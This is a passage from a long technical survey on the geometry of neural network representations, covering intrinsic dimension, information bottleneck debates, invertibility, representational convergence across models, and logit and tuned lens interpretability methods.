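Their results appear to conflict with those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found content strongest after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and compared nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained classifiers. A trained classifier can pick out the few directions that carry sentiment even if the representations vary more along others, but neighbours will share a label only if the label accounts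 for much of the distance between inputs. Content may therefore become readable during the expansion and begin to dominate distances after the compression. This fits a preliminary test on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, where Valeriani and colleagues found three peaks and neighbours most often shared a sentiment label at the first low point between them.

Later studies have found similar numbers. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the peak was about 19 to 22 in all six language models, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduced the middle peak using TwoNN on 100-word passages, and found a second, late peak in OLMo, Pythia and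 Qwen.

### Does the dimension really rise?

The pattern is easy to reproduce, but it can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension in the strict sense. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that intrinsic dimension can't increase across a Lipschitz layer, meaning one that stretches the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer can bend or crumple a two-dimensional sheet of points but can't make it three-dimensional. Affine maps, ReLU, pooling, residual connections and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz.

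The strict answer is even less useful for language models, because texts of a given length are isolated points, and a finite set of points has dimension zero at every layer.

Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment shows the same difference between the estimate and the strict definition. Random brightness gave the images one more way to vary, so it can't have lowered their true dimension, but the estimated dimension fell by ten.

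To find out what the estimators respond to, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama, Mistral and Pythia. In the early layers, the representations moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This moved the ratios of those distances towards 1 and raised the estimates. The number of neurons can't explain this, since it was 4,096 throughout, and the average angle between passages barely changed. The estimates closely followed an entropy measure of how evenly the variation is spread over straight directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the familiar curve as a change in that spread.

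That reading fits less well with the VGG-16 results, where the number of PCA directions followed much the same course before and after training, but TwoNN's estimate did not. This isn't a contradiction, because the two linear measures differ, but a close match between two curves doesn't show that one explains the other.

The proof also concerns a limit at ever smaller distances, which no experiment with a few thousand inputs can reach. Tightly crumpled paper appears to fill a volume if you look only at points a centimetre apart. At the distances between real inputs, a layer can make them vary in more ways, and the estimators may be measuring this correctly. If so, the "high-dimensional phase" is a stage at which the model spreads its inputs more evenly over many directions, and Cheng and colleagues' results about transfer still stand. The later fall in estimated dimension is not evidence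 that information has disappeared, because variation along a direction can become very small without reaching zero.

### The dispute over compression

Information theory gives a more direct measure of loss. The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. If a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, a representation that determines the label has one bit of mutual information with it. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a network should maximise I(T; Y), the information a layer T has about the label Y, while minimising I(X; T), the information T keeps about the input X, a trade-off called the information bottleneck.

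Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted how much information each layer held about the input and about the label during training. They reported a fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and then a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training, which takes over once the error is small, and linked it to good performance on new data.

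Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that none of this held in general. Networks with tanh activations showed compression, but linear and ReLU networks did not. The ReLU networks still did well on new data, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025). Compression also appeared when Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness by using all the training data for every step.

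Much of the trouble came from how mutual information was measured. In a network with no built-in randomness, the input determines the representation, so the mutual information between them, I(X; T), is either infinite or constant and can't show a compression phase. Researchers got values that changed during training by adding noise or sorting activations into bins.

Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and a neuron receives totals of 0.2 and 0.3 for two images. Tanh turns these into 0.197 and 0.291, which fall in different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the totals become 2 and 3 and the outputs 0.964 and 0.995, which fall in the same bin. The measured information drops, although the two outputs still differ and a later layer could tell them apart. ReLU would output 2 and 3, which are further apart than the 0.2 and 0.3 it would have output before.

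Better estimators haven't settled whether networks go through a compression phase. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one estimator designed for convolutional networks did not scale to networks as wide as VGG or ResNet. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) says many earlier analyses are unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists. But *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports the two predicted phases in a language model with 7 billion weights, while a smaller model completed only the first.

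The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that hidden layers compress irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues found this when the input contained both relevant and irrelevant parts, even though the layers' total information about the input could keep rising. The compression happened during fitting, without a separate phase.

### Networks that keep everything

A classifier doesn't have to lose anything before its final step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier whose layers all run backwards as well as forwards. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

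(b, a + F(b))

where F is a small network of the usual kind. To undo the block, we read b from the first half, compute F(b) again and subtract it from the second half. If a is 3, b is 5 and F(5) is 7, the output is (5, 10), and 10 − 7 recovers the 3. F itself can be as destructive as we like, because nobody ever has to invert it. Where other networks shrink the image by dropping values, i-RevNet rearranges them. It classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as an ordinary residual network, so discarding information along the way is not a requirement for doing well on a large and varied task.

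Nobody designed language models to be invertible, but they come close. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard text-generating transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different representation at its last token. A map with this property is injective. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their representations is an analytic function of the model's weights, a particularly smooth kind. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area.
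2. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights keeps the two prompts apart. For example, the last token can attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ.
3. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of giving two prompts the same representation, and gradient descent almost surely can't push the weights into that set later.

The proof requires smooth activation functions such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU. An engineer could break injectivity on purpose, for instance by giving two words identical starting vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the model's next-word probabilities and notes that the proof assumes exact numbers, while real models store rounded ones.

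Tests on real models suggest that rounding causes no collisions in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two prompts with the same representation in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then recovered prompts from the representations of all the tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method goes from left to right, trying possible next tokens until one reproduces the stored representation. It recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each.

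The theorem changes how we should read the other results. If the last token's representation identifies the whole prompt, it also determines the prompt's length. Probes became worse at predicting sentence length during the high-dimensional phase, so Cheng and colleagues describe their models as discarding it, but the length is still encoded in a form that a small probe with limited training can't extract. Similarly, if no two prompts ever share a representation, the exact mutual information between prompts and their representations can't fall during training. The compression in *Learning is Forgetting* must therefore come from a measure that treats some distinct representations as alike.

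Injectivity is also very weak evidence about what a model does with its input. Like the quotient result, it holds for random weights as much as for trained ones. A model could keep information about every comma in its input without that information ever affecting a prediction.

### Different images, same response

Metamers show what a network ignores. In human vision, metamers are colours that look identical although they contain different mixtures of wavelengths. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for models of vision and hearing. They recorded a layer's response to a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until the layer responded to it in nearly the same way.

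People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers. They often found those made from late layers completely unrecognisable, although the model still classified them like the originals. Other models often failed to recognise them too, so many of the ignored differences were specific to one network, and the task did not require ignoring them. Some changes to training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but a gap remained. A late layer can therefore group photographs correctly by class and also place meaningless patterns among them. Testing a probe only on photographs would never reveal this.

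In an ordinary classifier, ReLU and pooling may have erased the differences between a photograph and its metamer. But a network can also retain differences without using them. One version of i-RevNet turns a photograph of 150,528 numbers into a final representation of the same size, from which it computes 1,000 class scores. We could slightly alter that representation in at least 149,528 independent directions without changing any score. Running the network backwards would then give a different input with exactly the same scores, even though no layer before the readout had lost any information. We therefore have to try to recover the input to learn whether information is gone, and change that information and check the output to learn whether the network still uses it.

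## Whether the arrangement follows meaning

A network can learn to separate classes that have no meaning. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained ordinary classifiers on these labels. An Inception network, a type of convolutional network, learned every training label, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same design scored between 86% and 89% on new images when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels. Networks could also learn labels for images made of random noise.

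A classifier's last step draws flat boundaries, so a network that fits random labels has made random classes linearly separable in its last hidden layer. The classes can also reach neural collapse, which *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) found in networks wide enough to memorise random CIFAR-10 labels. He and Su measured their law of separation on training images, so the law alone does not show whether the arrangement follows meaning.

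Separation of new images is better evidence that the arrangement follows meaning than separation of training images, because a random rule can't carry over to new images. It shows that the network found some regularity that correlates with the labels, but that regularity could be in the background, such as the grass behind the dogs.

A network trained on random labels can still learn something about its images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training first on random labels could help a network when it later trained on new images. The labels contained no information, so anything useful it learned from them must have come from the images. Under some conditions the earlier training hurt instead, because the later layers had specialised.

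"Meaning" can refer to at least three things. An arrangement may follow the labels, grouping inputs that the trainer put in the same class. It may follow the statistics of the data, grouping inputs that share features, whatever their labels. Or it may follow human judgement, grouping inputs that people regard as the same kind of thing. These groupings usually coincide. Dogs, for example, share a label, look alike and count as one kind of animal. To find out which one a network follows, experimenters need cases where the groupings differ.

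### Groupings that the labels did not ask for

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained an 18-layer ResNet on the five labels. By the usual measures, its last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes, even though the labels did not distinguish the classes within a pair.

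To measure how complete this split was, the researchers reduced each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep near neighbours together, and split it in two with a clustering algorithm. They then trained a linear probe on the ten resulting groups. The probe sorted new images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. The researchers supplied the number of groups and matched the groups to class names in whichever way scored best, but the division itself came from the representations. It was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

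A second experiment did the reverse, splitting each class at random into two to make 20 labels. Early in training, the images formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. In both experiments, the grouping in the data appeared before the grouping in the labels.

Nearly collapsed classes can therefore keep finer structure in the small variation that remains, even though it wouldn't be visible in a plot of the whole layer. Yang and colleagues found this effect in ResNet and DenseNet, another convolutional design, but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the training settings.

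How well the network kept classes with the same label apart also depended on which classes were grouped together. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broad ones of five each, such as a class of vehicles. When the network trained on these broad labels, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, but buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from bicycles. When Yang and colleagues instead grouped the 100 classes at random, the network kept classes with the same label apart much better.

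This partly answers the earlier question about tabbies and Persians that share the label "cat". A network may separate them without separate labels, but only if they differ enough. In these cases, the differences that were small for the network were also small to a person. But bicycles and motorcycles look alike and have related meanings, so the experiment can't show whether the network used similarity in appearance or in meaning.

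### Why broad distinctions can come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a hierarchy of categories can form during training. Their network has two layers of weights and no activation function. It receives the identity of an item and must list the item's properties. Their small example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and a slightly fuller version of it shows the mechanism:

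| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition rewrites a table as a sum of patterns. Each pattern links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties, and has a strength s, its singular value. This table has four patterns. The pattern common to all the items has strength √7, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has strength √3, or about 1.73. The contrast between canary and salmon has strength 1, as does the contrast between oak and rose. The broad contrast is stronger than the narrow ones because more of the table varies with it.

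Let a be the strength of a pattern that the network has learned so far. If the weights start very small, a grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. When a is close to zero, growth is slow, because the adjustment to each layer's weights is proportional to the other layer's weights and both are tiny. The growth rate also depends on s, so strong patterns take off first. With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the network has half learned the common pattern at time 1.5, the animal–plant contrast at 2.2 and the narrow contrasts at 3.5. At time 2.2 it has learned only about 7% of the difference between a canary and a salmon. A network with a single layer of weights follows τ da/dt = s − a instead, and it learns every pattern at the same relative rate.

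The network makes temporary mistakes because it learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. Before it can distinguish a salmon from a canary, it treats the salmon as an average animal, and half the animals in the table fly. Its prediction for "salmon flies" rises to about 0.38 before falling back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who say that worms have bones.

The patterns also determine the final arrangement. In the hidden layer, the squared distance is 2 from canary to salmon and about 2.7 from canary to oak. Networks that start from small weights all end up with the same distances, though the arrangement may be rotated differently in each.

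Here the hierarchy comes entirely from the properties in the required output, because the theory assumes that the inputs have no similarities of their own. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, must output one class name per photograph, and "dog" has no more in common with "cat" than with "lorry". If every item in the table likewise had a single property that no other item shared, all the patterns would be equally strong and no broad distinction would come first. Any hierarchy in a classifier must therefore come mainly from the images, as the aeroplane and dog experiment suggests.

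### Where models and people disagree

Images can be similar in ways that people consider unimportant. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compares vision models with people on picking the odd one out of three images. A model's two most similar representations form a pair, and the remaining image is its answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

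There were three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contained broadly different things, fine triplets required distinctions within a category, and boundary triplets tested whether the model could tell where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the most common human answer, and a measure of how much people agreed with one another.

| Triplets | Agreement among people | Vision models |
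|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9 | 36.1 to 57.4 |
| Fine | 65.9 | 46.0 to 62.9 |
| Boundary | 89.2 | 70.4 to 93.7 |

Models trained on labels or on matching text were close to human agreement, or above it, on the boundary triplets, but they did much worse on broad relations. A vision transformer trained as a classifier scored lowest on broad relations, barely above chance. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had a similar texture, colour or background. DINOv2, which learns without labels, scored highest on broad relations. Two multimodal language models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly outperformed them.

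We would expect this if training on class labels rewards a network for separating lizards from other classes, but not for placing them near other animals. The broad-to-narrow order in Saxe and colleagues' theory doesn't apply here, because the labels contain no broad categories.

The human arrangement may still be present in a weaker form. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted an affine map to a large vision model's representations, using human answers from an existing set of triplets. On held-out triplets, the adjusted representations matched people's answers 61.7% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7%. An affine map can't bend the space, so the model must already have represented much of what people use, but its distances gave those directions too little weight. When the researchers used the adjusted model to retrain other models, coarse scores rose to between 65.7% and 68.6%.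 Classification from one labelled example per class improved in 32 of 40 tests, so the broader arrangement was also useful to the models.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such choices. They fitted a set of dimensions to 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgements and another to 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, which gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters then judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly semantic, such as "related to food". Semantic dimensions dominated for people, while the network relied more on visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

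The visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's convolutional layers, which come before the layer used in the main comparison. This fits Trim's expectation that early layers should make more sense as pictures and late ones as labels, but the shift from pictures to labels was incomplete.

A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works for its training images but has little to do with what the class means to people. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When a ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape about 22% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. A ResNet-50 trained on images with scrambled textures matched the shape about 81%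 of the time. The first network relied on texture because texture reliably predicted the labels in its training photographs.

Linear probes would score well on this network, because its representations of elephants and cats are linearly separable. This is also true for new photographs, as long as the elephants have their usual skin texture.

### Whether independently trained networks agree

If the data contain a structure that any good network must learn, separately trained networks should learn similar arrangements. Their coordinates won't match, as Maiorca's two versions of a Persian cat illustrate, so researchers need another way to compare the networks.

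One method is stitching. We take the early layers of network f and the late layers of network g, and train only an affine layer h to join them:

input → f₁ … f_k → h → g_(k+1) … g_m → output

If the combined network works well, f's representation contains the information g's late layers use, and an affine map is enough to convert it into a form they can use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of scenes. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, as we would expect if late layers depend more on the labels. Merullo and colleagues later joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could describe images and answer questions about them.

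The joining layer learns from data, so, like a probe, it may do some of the work. Maiorca's thesis describes a method without this weakness, relative representations, which Maiorca developed with Moschella and others. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs, called anchors, that both networks can process.
2. In each network, measure the angle between a new input's representation and each anchor's.
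3. Use the cosines of those angles as the input's new coordinates.

Suppose network A places two anchors, a cat and a lorry, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a Persian cat at (0.8, 0.6). The Persian's relative coordinates, which are its cosines with the two anchors, are 0.8 and 0.6. Network B has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees and tripled in size, with the anchors at (0, 3) and (−3, 0) and the Persian at (−1.8, 2.4). The cosines are still 0.8 and 0.6, so a later layer trained on A's relative coordinates could accept B's without retraining. Huh and colleagues report that such a method let the first part of an English text model work with the last part of a French one.

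The coordinates would stop matching if B had also stretched one axis more than the other. Maiorca's thesis covers fourteen contributions in vision, language, reinforcement learning and brain imaging. Some rely on angles, while others rely on distances or the overall shape of the space. Networks evidently share enough structure in many cases for representations to be exchanged between them, but no single kind of geometry seems to be preserved in every case.

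Huh and colleagues go further with their Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different data, training objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that images and text are both projections of the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure. They also argue that as the number of tasks grows, fewer representations can handle all of them, and that larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation.

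The test uses a score based on nearest neighbours in a set of captioned photographs. For each photograph, it takes the ten most similar photographs according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. If three of those captions belong to photographs among the ten, the score is 0.3, and the final score is the average over the set. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. Language models that predicted text better also had more neighbours in common with vision models, including vision models that had never trained on text.

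Scores between vision and language models reached about 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of every ten neighbours matched. With about 1,000 pairs, unrelated models would match on only 0.1 in ten. The models therefore do share structure, but it accounts for a small part of each model's close neighbourhoods. Huh and colleagues also point out that some information exists in only one kind of input. Touch, for example, can reveal a shape but not its colour.

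Several studies from 2026 re-examine the trend. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons large models can appear more alike than they are. CKA rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs, even for unrelated representations, and some of the models had eight times as many neurons in a layer as inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

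Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeating the whole analysis many times with shuffled captions and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly have the same inputs as neighbours, but found little evidence that the models' distances are converging, even among neighbours.

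Both halves of that conclusion are in dispute. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA family of language models, this correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. With a fixed middle or final layer, corrected CKA kept its original trend with model size, so global convergence remains an open question.

Koepke and colleagues, however, found that neighbour agreement fell sharply on larger sets of inputs when the number of neighbours stayed the same, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to the test becoming finer as the set grows. In a set of 1,000 photographs, a cat's ten nearest neighbours might be other animals, while in a set of a million they might all be ginger cats on sofas, and a caption may leave out the sofa. Agreement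 stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. This supports shared structure at a coarse scale, but provides little evidence about whether models agree on finer details.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations between inputs from exact distances, and finds that the relations converge across the whole set as well as locally. Its global test compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length. *From Plato to Aristotle* calculates that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the local one.

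Similar design may explain some of the similarity between models of the same type. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, and trained ones 0.612. A high score between two transformers therefore needn't come from anything they learned. Given what CKA can miss, the lower score after training doesn't show that training made the models less alike in what they represent. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

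The shared part may be small. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Some dimensions recurred across the networks, and these also matched human brain scans best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of the dimensions it shared most with other networks hardly changed its measured similarity to the brain. Because such measures favour properties with large variance, this result may reflect the broad outline of the representations more than everything the networks and the brain have in common.

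Even if networks agreed perfectly, their shared arrangement might not follow human meaning. Two classifiers that both rely on elephant skin will have similar neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this objection. If a state occurs for elephants and also for cats with elephant skin, similarity between networks can't show whether it represents elephants or a texture. The paper argues that explaining what a state represents also requires considering how the system uses it in a task. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results illustrate the gap between networks' arrangements and human meaning, since their models had rather different arrangements before retraining and became more alike when they learned from human judgements.

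### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show that networks can produce the same output for every input and still be organised very differently inside. They used small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so running a network on every point produces an image.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the site made altered copies of the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network. They then trained a second network of the same design to draw the same skull, using standard gradient-based methods, and its picture is almost identical to the first.

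Each neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could display its output as an image. In the Picbreeder network, many of these images shared the skull's left-right symmetry or corresponded to recognisable parts. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, the neurons' images were irregular patches, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because the network computes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated features affect each other. They hypothesise that large models may have the same fault, which could limit how well the models generalise and learn.

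The experiment is strong evidence that the right output doesn't guarantee a sensible internal arrangement, but it is weaker evidence about large models. The trained network was trained on only one skull, so nothing in its data showed that a mouth can open while the eyes stay the same. The Picbreeder network descended from a long series of different images, and people had selected each one. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because large models must handle many inputs and tasks, and training on a single picture involves almost none of that pressure. A closer test would be to train networks on many related skulls and check whether the same weights came to control the mouth in every skull.

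## What each depth of a language model represents

An image classifier sorts its inputs into a fixed list of classes. A language model instead takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 possible tokens, and Meta's Llama 2 has 32,000. Two unrelated passages may both have "the" as their next word, while a sentence and its translation have different next words. Grouping texts by the model's output would therefore put together many that have little in common.

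The model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token. Let h be that list of numbers after the final layer. Each token t in the vocabulary has an output vector u_t of the same length, and the model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

z_t = u_t · h
P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The scores are called logits, and the step that computes them is called the unembedding. The list h begins as a description of the current token, and the layers have to turn it into a prediction of the next one.

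### The logit lens

Because h has the same length at every depth, nothing prevents us from applying the unembedding early. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this method and named it the logit lens. To use it, we:

1. run the model on a text and save the residual stream after each layer
2. apply the model's final rescaling step to the saved list
3. compute the scores and probabilities as if that layer were the last

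*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the lens to a prompt that gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for its translation. The smallest Llama 2 model correctly outputs 花 ("flower"), but at intermediate layers the lens gives the English word "flower".

A made-up model with three numbers in its residual stream shows how this could happen. Suppose the output vectors are (2, −1, 0) for "flower", (1, 2, 0) for 花 and (−2, −1, 0) for "snow". The first number represents the idea of a flower, and the second represents Chinese as opposed to English. The third records that the answer should be in Chinese. No output vector uses it, but later layers can. Leaving out the rescaling, the readout is:

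| Depth | Residual stream | Scores: flower, 花, snow | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0, 4) | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Middle | (2, 0, 3) | 4, 2, −4 | 88%, 12%, 0% |
| Late | (2, 2, 0) | 2, 6, −6 | 2%, 98%, 0% |

At the middle depth the second number is zero, so the representation doesn't favour either language. "Flower" still gets 88%, because its output vector lies closer to the direction for the idea. The lens also can't show the third number at any depth, although the right answer depends on it.

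In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the guesses typically went from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to better guesses. After "an aut", for example, the guesses included "oreceptor" before ending at "oregressive". The final answer was often among the top candidates by the middle layers.

The logit lens depends on the layers using roughly the same coordinates. A model could make the same predictions while rotating its representations at every layer, and the lens would then show gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests that GPT-2 doesn't do this because residual connections carry the old coordinates forward by default, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. Under a penalty on squared weights, ten weights of size 1 add 10 to the penalty, while one weight of size 10 adds 100.

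nostalgebraist at first concluded that the model discarded the input token almost immediately, because the readout after one layer looked nothing like it. Readers suggested measuring the change from the input's side as well, and it then looked much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. In a text that repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", the lens showed the correct repetition only in the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information about the word to copy it, in a form that the lens did not reveal.

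### The tuned lens

The logit lens works badly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model. In one GPT-Neo example, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

The logit lens's readouts from intermediate layers favoured some tokens more than the model's final predictions did. Belrose and colleagues averaged the readouts over many texts and compared them with the average final prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 12 billion, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

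They identified two causes. The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they would add nothing, when their average contribution may be far from zero. The coordinates also drift with depth, and often change sharply at the final layer. The tuned lens corrects for both by applying an affine map before the readout, with a separate map for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The constants b stand in for the average contribution of the later layers, and the table A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. To find them, Belrose and colleagues:

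1. froze the language model and set each map to leave h unchanged
2. ran text through the model and compared each layer's readout with the model's final probabilities
3. adjusted A and b to reduce the mismatch, over 250 training steps

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the correct next token, so training does not reward it for learning facts about language that the model has not learned. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, and its error fell smoothly from layer to layer.

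A trained map could still pick up information that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the tuned lens at layer 18 of a Pythia model, then removed each one separately from the model. Directions that affected the lens more also affected the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The tuned lens has a different fault, which is that it can make a layer look finished when later layers still have work to do. In the flower example, suppose A adds two-thirds of the third number to the second. The middle row becomes (2, 2, 3), and the readout is 98% 花. The map has done the conversion into Chinese that the later layers were going to do, so the English stage no longer appears in the readout. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens for this reason, although it can miss information that a layer holds in a different format from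 the output's.

### From word pieces to predictions

Before researchers had these lenses, they used probes to find out which kinds of information appear at which depth. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested BERT for the steps that older language software carried out in sequence. Their probes could draw on a given layer and all the layers before it, so they could measure the gain Δ_l from adding layer l. They summarised each task by its "expected layer":

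expected layer = Σ l Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

Suppose a probe scores 70 on the input vectors alone, then 80, 88 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added in turn. The gains are 10, 8 and 2. The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers weighted by these gains, (1×10 + 2×8 + 3×2)/20 = 1.6. By this measure and a second one, parts of speech came first in BERT, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which words refer to the same thing).

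The order held only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. They switched to an organisation, the team, only after labelling it as the thing being smoked. A later step in the supposed pipeline helped to correct an earlier one.

An expected layer can also be low because a task has many easy cases. Tenney and colleagues found this for labelling entities by type, where many examples needed little context but performance kept improving into the higher layers. For some semantic tasks, the relevant information was spread across nearly the whole network. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found a similar spread within a single task, part-of-speech tagging, in a Dutch model and a multilingual one. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022),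 Niu, Lu and Penn used a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed. They found patterns stronger than the one linked to depth, and questioned whether depth was the right way to explain BERT at all.

A newer proposal divides the layers by the work they do on the way to a prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights, and suggested four stages:

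| Stage | Proposed work | Some of the evidence |
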